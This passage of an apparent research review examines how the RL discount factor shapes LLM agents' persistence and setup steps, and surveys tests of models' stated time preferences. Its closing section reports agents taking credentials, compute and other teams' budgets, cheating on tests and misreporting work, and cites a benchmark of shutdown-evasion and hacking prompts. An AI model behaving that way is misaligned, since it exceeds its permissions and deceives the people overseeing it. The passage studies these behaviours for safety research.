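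A discounted objective trades some success for speed, so these losses don't necessarily mean that training failed. A rough check is to multiply each success rate by 0.95 once for every turn after the first, using the average number of turns. By this measure, the discounted 4B agent did better than the undiscounted one at every difficulty. The discounted 9B agent did better on easy tasks (0.45 against 0.43) but worse on hard ones (0.030 against 0.041). The discount therefore seems to have harmed the 9B agent's learning on hard tasks more than a preference for speed would justify. This conclusion is only tentative, because the check ignores progress rewards and the averages include failed attempts.

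The pressure toward short attempts came from how discounting assigned credit during training. Ma and colleagues collected 456 groups of attempts in which every attempt succeeded. At γ = 0.95, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit per turn in 92% to 94% of groups, depending on model size. When they recalculated credit for the same attempts at γ = 1, the figure fell to between 5% and 16%.

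By chance, the shortest of eight attempts in a group would rank first about 12.5% of the time. The two smaller models' figures, 5% and 6%, are lower, probably because of the progress rewards. At γ = 1, a turn's return falls only when the agent passes a check, so an attempt that spends longer reading before its first change has a higher average return. As the earlier alarm example showed, this doesn't favour reading over acting.

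Another test applied the discount only in groups where every attempt succeeded. Completion was 71.7%, 73.6% and 74.3% at the three model sizes. Compared with no discount, this made no difference at 4B and lowered completion by 4 to 5 points at the larger sizes. Larger models succeed more often, so they probably have more groups whose attempts differ mainly in length.

The rest of the loss came from discounting rewards in groups that contained failures. At γ = 0.95, the first turn of a 31-turn success gets only 0.21 from the final reward, compared with 0 for a turn in a failure. Turn-level credit is therefore a weak signal of which early steps made success possible, although comparing whole attempts without discounting still separates successes from failures.

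These experiments don't isolate the effect of a terminal reward, since ProCredit and this version of GiGPO both use progress rewards. They also count turns without classifying them, so they don't show whether the missing turns included reading documentation, checking results or carrying out part of the request.

### A guessing game

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GEM's number-guessing game, in which the agent must find a number from 1 to 50. Lower values of the discount factor γ led to fewer guesses, and the agent converged on binary search, which halves the remaining range with each guess.

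In a number-guessing game with a single reward of 1 for the correct guess and enough turns for either strategy to finish, binary search and counting up from 1 have the same expected return at γ = 1. At γ = 0.9, binary search has an expected return of 0.67 and counting has 0.20. Discounting can favour the faster strategy here without lowering the success rate.

Binary search is also a form of preparation. A first guess of 25 is no more likely to be correct than a first guess of 1, but it reveals more about where to look next. The discount therefore encouraged the agent to gather useful information, because doing so shortened the rest of the attempt.

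The same reasoning applies to tools that save time. Suppose an agent can finish a task in 20 turns, or spend 3 turns writing a script that reduces the remaining work to 10. If it succeeds 80% of the time either way, both routes have an expected return of 0.80 at γ = 1. At γ = 0.95, writing the script has an expected return of 0.43, compared with 0.30 for starting at once. An undiscounted objective favors setup only if it makes success more likely, so discounting can encourage some time-saving acquisition steps that γ = 1 does not.

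### Household and shopping tasks

In *Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation with tasks such as cleaning a cloth and putting it in a dresser. The agent could take up to 50 steps per attempt. Their method merges eight attempts at a task into one map of the states the agent visited and the actions it took, then estimates each state's discounted chance of success. It credits each action by how much better it is than the average action from that state.

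*Back to the Definition* (Yao, Fu et al., 2026) uses a similar map and also tests agents on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, with a limit of 15 steps. The table gives success rates from both papers.

| γ | Ren and colleagues, ALFWorld | Yao and colleagues, ALFWorld | Yao and colleagues, WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | – | 95.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.9 | – | 96.1% | 79.2% |
| 0.95 | 95.6% | 96.4% | 78.1% |
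| 0.97 | – | 96.9% | 80.5% |
| 0.98 | 96.1% | – | – |
| 0.99 | 95.3% | 96.9% | 81.0% |
| 1 | 93.4% | – | – |

Yao and colleagues found that results mostly improved as γ rose towards 0.99, which they attribute to the final reward reaching earlier steps more easily. They didn't test γ = 1, and the convergence argument for their method requires a value below 1. Ren and colleagues found that success was 2.7 points lower at γ = 1 than at γ = 0.98. Together, these results suggest that a mild discount works best in this environment.

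The drop at γ = 1 amounts to only three or four of the 128 test episodes that Ren and colleagues used per run. They report all these figures as averages of three runs, but three runs of 128 episodes cannot average 93.36%, the figure at γ = 1. Two runs can, with 239 successes in 256 episodes. The result without a discount may therefore rest on less data than the others.

However, there is a plausible reason for a real difference. Suppose that from the same state, one action leads to success in 4 steps and another in 12. At γ = 0.98 their values are 0.92 and 0.78, so the method gives more credit to the action with the shorter route. At γ = 1 both values are 1, so the actions receive the same step-level credit. An agent that still takes unnecessary steps after training is more likely to reach the 50-step limit and fail.

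Yao and colleagues give an example in which every attempt at the cloth task succeeded. In one attempt, the agent took the cloth to the dresser without cleaning it first and had to correct its mistake. Their method gave that detour a negative advantage. Since no attempt failed, the difference in value could come only from the discount.

These discounts don't make the overall objective strongly favor speed. Ren and colleagues combine the step-level credit with an ordinary, undiscounted GRPO advantage for the whole attempt. Both methods also rescale credit among actions from the same state, which makes small differences in value matter more. When Yao and colleagues removed this rescaling from a simpler version of their method, success on ALFWorld fell from 96.1% to 71.3%.

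GraphGPO, an earlier method that ranks actions by their distance from success, discounts much more heavily, with a discount factor of 0.10 per step on ALFWorld according to Ren and colleagues. If this were the training objective, success ten steps away would be worth one ten-billionth of immediate success. Yet Yao and colleagues list a 92.7% success rate for GraphGPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. GraphGPO rescales rewards within each state, so the discount mainly determines how it ranks nearby alternatives.

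### Kevin and scores at every turn

Kevin, the model that writes code for graphics processors, received a score after each turn. Baronio and colleagues gave a correct program 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation, and an incorrect program 0. During training, an attempt always took four turns, in which the model could improve its program, so γ could not encourage it to finish early.

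Here γ determines how much credit a turn gets for better programs in later turns. Baronio and colleagues first tried crediting each turn with only its own score, but then early failures that led to good programs got no credit. They also tried crediting every turn with the best score in the attempt, but this ignored each turn's contribution and used training data inefficiently.

They then compared discount factors (γ) of 0.4 and 0.8, rewarding each turn with either the sum or the maximum of the discounted scores from that turn onward. The sum with γ = 0.4 worked best in tests with eight turns. The maximum did better with γ = 0.8 when the model had fewer turns.

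A high γ can distort a sum. Suppose the first program in an attempt fails, the second is correct but runs at half the standard speed, and the third is correct and 20% faster than the standard.

| Turn | Own score | Summed return, γ = 0.4 | Summed return, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, incorrect | 0 | 0.56 | 1.60 |
| 2, correct but slow | 0.8 | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| 3, correct and fast | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

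At γ = 0.8, the incorrect program gets more credit than the best one, partly because more scored turns follow it. At γ = 0.4, the incorrect program still gets credit for leading to a better one, but less than either correct program gets. A single terminal reward doesn't create this problem, because having more turns left doesn't increase the total. Kevin's results are therefore weak evidence about how to discount a terminal reward.

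The experiments do show that training can make a model start worse but improve more in later turns. On its first turn, the version trained with summed scores and γ = 0.4 wrote slower programs than the other versions, and fewer of them were correct, but it improved most over eight turns. Baronio and colleagues also compared Kevin with a model trained on single attempts. With 16 attempts of eight turns each, both produced a correct program for 82% of tasks. Kevin's best programs ran at an average of 1.10 times the standard speed, compared with 0.85 for the other model.

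### Very short and very long attempts

*Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (Ding, Le and colleagues, 2025) used a method called GTPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code, with at most three turns. GTPO discounts the return at each turn by a factor γ. Average accuracy on two benchmarks was 45.4% at γ = 0.5, 45.1% at 0.7, 46.9% at 0.9 and 46.2% at 1 (no discounting).

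The runs with γ = 0.9 and γ = 1 may differ in more than the discount. GTPO normally gives a wrong answer partial credit if its code resembles the code in correct attempts. On both benchmarks, the scores for γ = 1 are identical to those of a run without this partial credit. If they come from the same run, partial credit could explain the better result at γ = 0.9. Without partial credit, adding the discount lowered average accuracy from 46.2% to 45.3%. With three turns and γ = 0.9, even the first turn receives 81% of the final reward, so a large effect from discounting would be surprising.

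*GROW* (Wu, Luo et al., 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to play Minecraft from screen images. Other agents in the paper's tests averaged roughly 300 to 400 steps per task. The reward is 1 for verified success and 0 otherwise, and GROW multiplies it by 0.995 for each step before the end. It then compares each step's discounted reward with the average over all steps in the group.

The resulting agent completed 59.6% of navigation and mining tasks, 68.4% of crafting tasks and 49.0% of combat tasks. The best earlier agents completed 50.4%, 39.1% and 39.2%, respectively. These gains come from the whole training method, including 3 million examples used before reinforcement learning, so they don't measure the effect of the discount. But they show that an agent can learn tasks hundreds of steps long with a discounted terminal reward.

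Even this mild discount has a large effect over a long attempt. In a successful attempt of 300 steps, the first step gets a credit of 0.22, while the average step gets 0.52. If all attempts in a group are this long and more than about 43% succeed, the first step of a success gets a negative advantage. This offset is the same for every first action, so it need not change which action training favours on average. But it adds noise to the credit for early steps, where preparation usually happens.

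### Why the results differ

The studies differ in how they reward turns, what they compare each turn with, and how long their tasks are.

| Study | Length of an attempt | Reward | Each turn's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 14 to 34 turns on average | Progress and final success | All turns at the same task |
| Liu and colleagues, guessing game | At most 6 guesses with binary search | Includes rewards per turn | All turns in the training batch |
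| Ren and colleagues | Up to 50 steps | Final success, with a small penalty for invalid actions | Other actions from the same state |
| Yao and colleagues | Up to 50 or 15 steps | Final success, with a small penalty for invalid actions | Other actions from the same state |
| Baronio and colleagues | 4 turns | A score for every program | All turns at the same task |
| Ding and colleagues | Up to 3 turns | Final answer, with a small penalty for format errors | All turns across sampled attempts |

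Task length explains part of the conflict. At γ = 0.95, the first of six guesses receives 77% of the final reward, while the first turn of a 31-turn AppWorld attempt receives 21%. The guessing game also has a strategy that is fast and certain to succeed. On the harder AppWorld tasks, agents that took fewer turns solved fewer tasks, which suggests that much of the extra work was necessary.

Length can't explain the ALFWorld results, because attempts there can also last 50 steps, yet Ren and colleagues got better results at γ = 0.95 than at γ = 1. The baseline that returns are compared with may matter more. Suppose a task takes 20 turns, all of them necessary. At γ = 0.95, the return rises from 0.38 on the first turn to 1 on the last, with an average of 0.64. A method that compares each turn with the average over all turns gives early turns negative advantages and late turns positive ones,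 just because of their position. If the method compares only actions taken from the same state, most of this difference disappears, and the discount mainly separates direct routes from detours.

GiGPO's results fit this explanation. At its usual γ of 0.95, it outperformed GRPO on ALFWorld in Ren and colleagues' tests, by 89.3% to 77.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On AppWorld, it did worse than GRPO at all three model sizes. An ALFWorld state includes the agent's location, what it is holding and the available commands, but Ma and colleagues defined an AppWorld state by which acceptance checks the agent had passed. An agent that had just started reading and one about to make its first change would therefore be in the same state, and the discount would favour the second. The models and tasks also differed, so this comparison doesn't prove that the state definition caused the difference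 in results.

The guessing game shows most clearly how γ affects the objective, because the discount there is part of the return that the algorithm maximizes. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues and by Ren and colleagues, γ changes the credit for individual turns, but whole attempts are still compared without discounting. Ma and colleagues note that the two parts of their advantage optimize the same objective only at γ = 1. The losses on AppWorld could therefore come partly from conflict between these two parts, as well as from a preference for shorter attempts.

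Three of these papers give success rates at γ = 1, but none varies only the discount while using a purely terminal reward. Moonshot AI published no undiscounted comparison for Kimi-Researcher. The best-supported conclusion is that a discount of 0.95 per turn can reduce success on long tasks when the method pools turns from different stages of a task. There is much less evidence against milder discounts such as 0.99, and some evidence in their favour.

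### The missing experiment on setup steps

None of these studies counts setup or acquisition steps as an outcome. A fall in the average number of turns could mean less preparation, fewer repeated mistakes or less checking at the end. Ding and colleagues come somewhat closer by plotting the share of attempts that contain code, which reached nearly 98% under GTPO and levelled off around 85% under GRPO. But the two training methods differ in several ways, and writing code is part of the task as well as a possible form of setup.

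A direct test would give agents tasks with an optional setup phase and record whether they use it. For example, an agent might succeed 60% of the time if it starts immediately and 70% if it first completes a fixed sequence of setup turns. Setup would take 2, 5, 20 or 40 turns, depending on the task. If the remaining work takes equally long with or without setup, the discounted objective predicts the following choices.

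| γ per turn | Longest setup worth taking | 2 turns | 5 turns | 20 turns | 40 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3 turns | Yes | No | No | No |
| 0.98 | 7 turns | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 0.995 | 30 turns | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 | No limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The main outcome would be the share of attempts that complete the setup. If agents trained at γ = 1 skipped the 40-turn setup, something other than the stated objective must be discouraging long preparation. The researchers would need a high turn cap and no length or KL penalty, because a low cap or either penalty could also make agents skip the setup.

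To test the objective separately from the credit estimate, researchers could multiply the final score by γ once for each turn after the first and train on the result with an undiscounted algorithm. A second set of runs could leave the score unchanged and apply γ only when assigning credit to turns. If agents did less setup only in the second set, the credit estimator would be the cause.

The starting model would also have to complete the setup often enough for training to reinforce it. Otherwise, an agent might skip a 40-turn setup only because it never reached the end of one. Brief training on examples could raise the completion rate to, say, 20% at every setup length. Tasks where setup doesn't affect success could serve as a control. On these tasks, training with γ = 1 should not systematically change how often agents complete the setup, while training with a discount should make them complete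 it less often.

Testing for acquisition requires a matched comparison between two setup sequences of the same length that raise success on the current task by the same amount. One could retrieve a file that helps only with that task, and the other could obtain administrator access, which would be useful for many tasks. The objective gives both the same value at every γ. If the starting model chose both equally often but agents chose administrator access more often after training, the difference would have to come from how the model learns or generalizes. The researchers could then offer both options on new tasks where neither helps, to see whether agents still choose administrator access more often.

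Such a test would need more than three runs per setting. If the share of attempts with setup had a standard deviation of 5 points across runs, detecting a 5-point difference with 80% power would take about 16 runs per setting, or 64 runs for four discounts. Ma and colleagues' 4B agents reached 70% success on development tasks after six hours of training on four processors. If each run needed the same amount of training, the main comparison would take about 1,500 processor-hours.

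## Tests of time preference in trained models

Training a model with γ = 1 does not necessarily make it patient in every sense. A model could work through 200 tool calls on a programming task and still advise a user to take $100 today over $105 next month. The table distinguishes four senses of "patient."

| Sense of patience | Example | What an undiscounted terminal reward does |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerating long episodes | Continuing to debug after 200 tool calls | Gives a late success full value |
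| Planning within an episode | Building a test environment before writing code | Rewards the plan if it raises the chance of success |
| Choosing later, larger payoffs when asked | Picking $105 in a month over $100 today | Nothing, unless a grader scores such answers |
| Caring about outcomes after the episode | Spending effort on something that helps only a later user | Nothing |

Undiscounted training can directly reinforce persistence and preparation when they make success more likely, unless length penalties, caps or the credit estimator prevent this.

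When a model is asked whether it would take a payment now or in a month, the training discount applies to steps in the episode, not to the month mentioned in the prompt. The episode ends a few tokens later whichever option the model picks. If the episode has only one turn, a per-turn γ has nothing to discount, so training at γ = 0.95 and at γ = 1 would produce the same update. Training could still teach a model to prefer the later payment, but only if the grader scored that answer higher.

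Habits that a model learns over steps might generalize to dates, although converting steps directly to clock time gives absurd results. If each turn takes ten seconds, a model trained at γ = 0.99 per turn that applied the same rate to clock time would value $100 an hour from now at about $2.70. Outcomes after the episode ends have no weight at any γ.

Researchers have mostly tested the third sense, by asking models to choose between payments. The results are relevant to γ only if undiscounted training indirectly changes such choices.

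### What a choice between two payments measures

Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, reduce decisions about delay in biology, economics and machine learning to one rule: wait while the reward grows faster than the agent discounts it. For a single choice at a constant discount rate d, the agent should wait if

ln(later amount / earlier amount) > d × delay

With $100 now and $105 in a year, the left side is 0.049, so an agent waits if its d is below 4.9% a year. But d can include more than impatience. An agent might not mind waiting at all, but see a 2% annual risk that the payer will default and be able to earn 4% in a savings account. It should then behave as if d were about 6% and take the $100.

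An observer who sees only the choices can't tell these causes apart. Tannira and Bettencourt show that slower growth in the reward is indistinguishable from faster discounting, and note that discount rates measured in people only weakly predict behaviour outside the laboratory. The same may be true of models, so a stated choice about money is poor evidence of how an agent will behave in a real task.

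### EconEvals

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to choose on a user's behalf between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. They raised the later sum in small steps, such as 10 cents at a time from $100.10 to $105 for the one-month delay. They asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options in half the repetitions, which gave 4,800 answers per model. A model's score is the annual interest rate that best fits its choices, so a lower score means more patience.

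Scores ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives results for nine of the models.

| Model | All delays | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.9% | 12.1% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 8.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
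| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 5.8% | 4.3% | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| o4-mini | 3.9% | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |

The newer Claude models were more patient than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's break-even payment for a one-year delay was about $110, compared with about $105 for Claude 4.5 Opus. Patience increased unevenly across releases, as Claude 4.1 Opus had a discount rate of 7.5%, higher than that of the earlier Claude 4 Sonnet. Choices also became more consistent. On a scale where 1 means that a single interest rate explains every choice, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.80 and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 0.95.

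By contrast, the implied discount rate rose between Google's models, from 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In one of 20 trials, the newer model chose $100 now over $105 in a month, turning down a return of about 59% a year. Its explanation mentioned the value of ready cash, the risk of default and the effort of tracking a future payment for only $5 more. A fixed inconvenience worth $1 would add about 12 percentage points to the implied rate at one month but only 1 point at one year, which could help explain why this model's rate is so much higher for the shortest delay. Another possible explanation is hyperbolic discounting, common in people, in which the discount rate falls as the delay grows.

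If reinforcement learning on long reasoning made models much more patient in this sense, reasoning models should score noticeably differently from other models. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, scored 4.1%, and o4-mini, which is, scored 3.9%. OpenAI released both in the same week of April 2025. The similar scores are only weak evidence against a large effect, because the two models probably differ in many other ways and OpenAI hasn't published the discount factor for either.

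Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the scores. When Fish and colleagues told 15 of the models which interest rate the user wanted to apply, every model chose correctly at least 94% of the time, even with payments close to the break-even point. Adding one of 36 user names to the prompt made little difference in the six models they tested, though a name is a small change.

Twelve of the 16 scores fall between 3.8% and 6.9%, roughly what a user might expect from savings or a cautious investment. A model could produce such a score without having any time preference. It could compare the return on the later payment with a familiar interest rate, which is sound financial advice.

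### A questionnaire and a search that disagree

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, report that language models discount the future 3 to 8 times less steeply than people. They used a standard psychological questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. Its scoring assumes hyperbolic discounting, in which an amount A that arrives in D days is worth

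A / (1 + kD)

today. A higher k means less patience. The human control group had a k of about 0.013, so $100 in 30 days was worth about $72 to them. Qwen3-4B had a k of 0.0025 and Qwen3-8B 0.0016, which make the same payment worth $93 and $95. The low end of the published range comes from Qwen3-4B in the role of a heroin user, with a k of 0.0041. Without that role, the two models' rates were 5 to 8 times below the human figure.

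Rios-Sialer and colleagues then varied the later payment in each question, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find the amount at which the model's answer flipped.

| Measure | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Human controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| k from the questionnaire | 0.0025 | 0.0016 | 0.013 |
| Questions with a flip point | 26 of 27 | 8 of 27 | Not tested |
| Mean k from the search | 0.076 | 0.084 | Not tested |
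| Median k from the search | 0.018 | 0.057 | Not tested |

By this measure the models look less patient than people, since their mean discount rates are about six times the human figure. The comparison isn't exact, because a few extreme answers heavily affect the means and the human figure comes from the questionnaire. Still, two ways of questioning the same models led to opposite conclusions about whether they are more patient than people.

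The results remained unclear when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Qwen3-4B had a flip point on only 10 of the 27 questions. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, and at a lower amount in the same search it had mentioned inflation as a reason not to wait. Playing a heroin user, Qwen3-8B agreed to wait 117 days for $54 it could have had immediately, reasoning that this might be practice in impulse control. Some answers contradicted the reasoning before them. For example, Qwen3-4B explained why it would take $14 today and then chose the later payment.

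The discount rates measured in larger models also depend on the method. An unspecified version of Claude had a k of 0.0016 on the questionnaire, or about 57% a year for a 30-day delay. In EconEvals, the Claude models' annual rates for a one-month delay were between 5.8% and 12.2%. The two tests used different amounts and recipients, and perhaps different versions of Claude, but a five- to tenfold gap makes it hard to speak of a single discount rate for Claude.

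### Choices under a deadline

In another experiment, Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Each model answered 960 prompts, most of which included a time horizon, the date by which the outcome mattered. When the horizon was one, two or five years, only the $20,000 would arrive in time, so choosing the larger sum was a mistake rather than a sign of patience.

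Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 almost always made the right choice at these horizons. Qwen3-4B did so only 24% of the time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version that answers without extended reasoning, was right 50% of the time, but its choices depended mostly on the order of the options. Reversing the order changed its answer in at least 94% of the pairs.

The Claude models took the short-term option at every horizon below ten years and switched to the long-term option at ten. Correct reasoning about whether the money would arrive would produce this pattern, because the larger payment arrives at exactly ten years. Rios-Sialer and colleagues instead interpret it as a simple cutoff rule. Their better evidence is that the answers of the two smaller Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, became sensitive to the order of the options at horizons of 20 and 50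 years. Moving the larger payment to year three would test the interpretation directly, since a model that reasons about delivery should then switch at year three.

Prompts with no stated horizon come closer to measuring patience. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year payment 94% of the time and GPT-5.4 chose it 88% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 55% of the time, but that averages 94% when the short-term option came first and 17% when it came second. Choosing the ten-year payment doesn't require much patience, because waiting an extra nine and a half years for $100,000 instead of $20,000 is equivalent to a return of about 17% a year. Even a model with the highest rate in EconEvals should wait.

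### Choices that fit no regular discounting

A discount rate describes a model's choices only if they respond to delay in an orderly way. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested this with delays of up to 180 days and payments of up to about $85. They fitted each model's chance of choosing the later payment to the formula

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁ × delay + b₂ × premium)

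where the premium is the percentage by which the later payment exceeds the earlier one, and σ converts any number into a probability. For a regular discounter, b₁ is negative and b₂ is positive, so a longer delay requires a larger premium.

With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-4B showed the reverse of the expected pattern. According to the fitted formula, it required a smaller premium for longer delays. Most of the models that Tak and colleagues tested, which included versions of Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3, also departed from the expected pattern. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, which required larger premiums for longer delays with reasoning on or off, though the premiums differed between the two modes.

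Some of these irregular results might come from sparse data. If a model nearly always chooses the later payment, the estimated effect of delay depends on a few answers. But general weakness at comparing payoffs can't fully explain the results, because Qwen3-4B, with reasoning turned on, chose between gambles and certain payments almost exactly according to expected value. The irregularities may also occur mainly in smaller models, since a single interest rate fitted most of the choices in EconEvals fairly well.

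### Moving the answer with one sentence

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) tested how easily an instruction could change a model's choices. The researchers gave 12 models a series of choices between small payments, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked at which question the model would first switch to the later payment. The prompt told the model to be future-oriented in one condition and present-oriented in another. The researchers converted the answers into discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95, so the instruction could shift the average factor by at most 0.33.

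Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, came near that maximum. Most of the others moved much less, and GPT-4o was among those that moved in the wrong direction. Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial.

The result for DeepSeek-Reasoner is especially relevant because the model was an updated version of DeepSeek-R1, whose published training recipe has no discount. If the update was also trained without a discount, that training did not give the model a fixed level of stated patience, since one sentence could move its answers across almost the whole scale. Both responsive models also favoured later payments when the prompt cast them as a finance minister, and earlier ones when it described a national disaster. They may have been predicting what a person in that situation would choose, since a stake of only about 20 cents gave them little other basis for a choice.

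### Locating and shifting time preference in a 4B model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the source of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's choices in its internal activations. They used probes, simple classifiers trained on those activations, to distinguish short-term from long-term orientation. The best probe, at layer 26, was 99.2% accurate.

A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. The researchers therefore used activation patching. They ran the model on pairs of prompts with different time horizons, copied one component's activation from one run into the other, and checked whether the choice changed. Activation patching and gradient-based estimates, which take less compute, pointed to layers 17 to 35, and particularly to layer 24's attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens.

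In these layers, time horizons from seconds to centuries formed ordered clusters. At the few tokens between the user's message and the model's reply, a two-way split between short-term and long-term preference replaced this ordering. The model therefore represents time in finer detail than its choices show.

To shift the preference, the researchers added a vector to the model's activations while it was running. At layer 22, this multiplied the odds of a long-term completion over a short-term one by about 3.4, roughly equivalent to raising its probability from 54% to 80%. Adding the opposite vector made short-term completions more likely. The vectors also shifted open-ended answers between dealing with immediate problems and planning long-range strategy. Slightly larger vectors made the writing worse.

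This location is broad because layers 17 to 35 make up about half of the network. The same layers carry unrelated information, such as how reliable a chain of reasoning has been so far. In a comparison of nine Qwen3 models, patching attention at the most important depth restored 86% to 92% of the effect in the smallest models but only 18% to 30% in those with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The mechanism therefore seems more spread out in larger models, and steering a frontier model may be harder.

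The vector may also encode the topic and style of long-term planning, in addition to any willingness to wait for a larger payoff. The researchers didn't test whether it makes an agent do more setup before a task. They examined only a finished model, so the result can't show whether pre-training, instruction tuning or reinforcement learning created the preference.

### Other sources of apparent patience

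The models may have learned their patience from human text, which records impatient choices but also contains a great deal of advice to save and to resist temptation. If models simply copied people's choices, their questionnaire scores should have been close to the human figure of 0.013, but they were far lower. In some cases, the advice seems to have had more influence than the choices. When Qwen3-8B played a heroin user, its reasoning described recovery and self-control, and it chose the later payment on 22 of 27 questions, although heroin users in the original human study were less patient than the control group.

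Instruction tuning can change how a model handles time without changing its overall preference. When a deadline ruled out the larger payment, one version of Qwen3-4B still favoured it, while the other chose according to the order of the options. Without a deadline, both versions chose the ten-year payment in 96% to 99% of cases. Because these rates are close to the maximum, the test could have missed a difference in patience between them.

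Norms about giving advice probably matter most in EconEvals, where the model was choosing for someone else. A careful adviser would consider the user's need for cash, the risk of default and the going interest rate, much as Gemini 3 Pro Preview did in its explanation, and then calculate a threshold from them. A model that just picks the larger number can also appear perfectly patient, because it will always wait.

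For frontier models, financial convention and competent arithmetic can account for most of the EconEvals scores without any effect of γ. For the small models, wording and order affect the answers so strongly that it is unclear whether they have a stable preference. However, these experiments weren't designed to separate the possible sources, and they don't rule out some contribution from undiscounted training.

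### The missing before-and-after comparison

None of these studies tests the same model just before and just after reinforcement learning, or compares copies trained at different values of γ. The closest comparisons are between versions of Qwen3-4B and between the Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3. Neither Olmo 3 version showed regular discounting. The versions of each model differ in training data and response style as well as in any reinforcement learning, and the studies don't report γ for any of them.

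In a suitable experiment, researchers would take a model that can already use tools and train copies of it on the same multi-turn tasks at γ = 0.95, 0.99 and 1 per turn. As in the earlier proposal for testing setup steps, they would build the discount into the final score and remove other pressures to finish quickly. The tasks would contain nothing about saving, interest or waiting for money. Another copy would receive only supervised training on successful attempts, to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of extra practice. The original model and every copy would then take the same tests.

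| Sense of patience | Test | Expected effect of a higher γ |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerating long episodes | Turns worked before giving up on tasks that need at least 40 | More turns |
| Planning within an episode | Share of attempts that complete a useful optional setup phase | A larger share |
| Stated choice, in turns | A 60% chance of success now or 70% after n more turns | Longer acceptable waits, if training generalizes |
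| Stated choice, in money | Payments now or later, as in EconEvals | A lower implied interest rate, if training generalizes more widely |
| Outcomes after the episode | Giving up part of the current score to help a later, unrelated user | None that the objective predicts |

The question about turns would test whether a model can apply its training to a described choice. If the model carried over the discount exactly, the longest wait it accepted would match the longest worthwhile setup in the earlier proposal, such as 3 turns at γ = 0.95. If training changed these answers but not the choices about money, the effect would be limited to the kind of delay the model had experienced.

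In the money questions, researchers would need to separate a model's patience from its financial advice. The prompt could guarantee payment, state that the user has plenty of cash and give a savings rate of 0%, 2% or 8%. A model whose break-even rate simply followed the stated savings rate would be applying a rule of finance. If copies of the model still differed when the savings rate was 0%, that would be better evidence of patience. They would also ask some questions about payments to the model itself, reverse the order of the options and check that longer delays required larger premiums.

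With a small open model, the researchers could also measure activations along the direction that Rios-Sialer and colleagues used for steering. If changing γ shifted both the model's stated choices and its activations along that direction, training would probably have altered the model's general representation of time preference. If only persistence and setup changed, the model would have learned to tolerate delay in its tasks without becoming more patient about anything else.

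## Setup and acquisition observed in trained agents

Agents have taken credentials, computing power and other teams' budgets while working to finish a task. They have also cheated on tests and reported work they hadn't done. Both kinds of behaviour are consistent with an undiscounted objective, so neither is much evidence about the discount unless we know the conditions in which it occurred.

### Instrumental goals in written answers

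*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) compared models trained by different kinds of reinforcement learning to see whether some were more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 prompts in six categories, including evading shutdown, hacking computer systems and running copies of the model. Models also differ in size, data and developer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

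In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) avoided much of this problem by following one model through training. They gave the same prompts to 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, and had GPT-4o judge the answers.

| Stage of training | Answers judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% |
| After training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.2% |
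| Verifiable rewards, step 175 | 34.2% |
| Verifiable rewards, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Verifiable rewards, step 275 | 38.2% |
| Verifiable rewards, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe a rise early in reinforcement learning followed by a fall. But most of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 is well above the versions on either side, and a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the answers at that step, so the peak may be noise.

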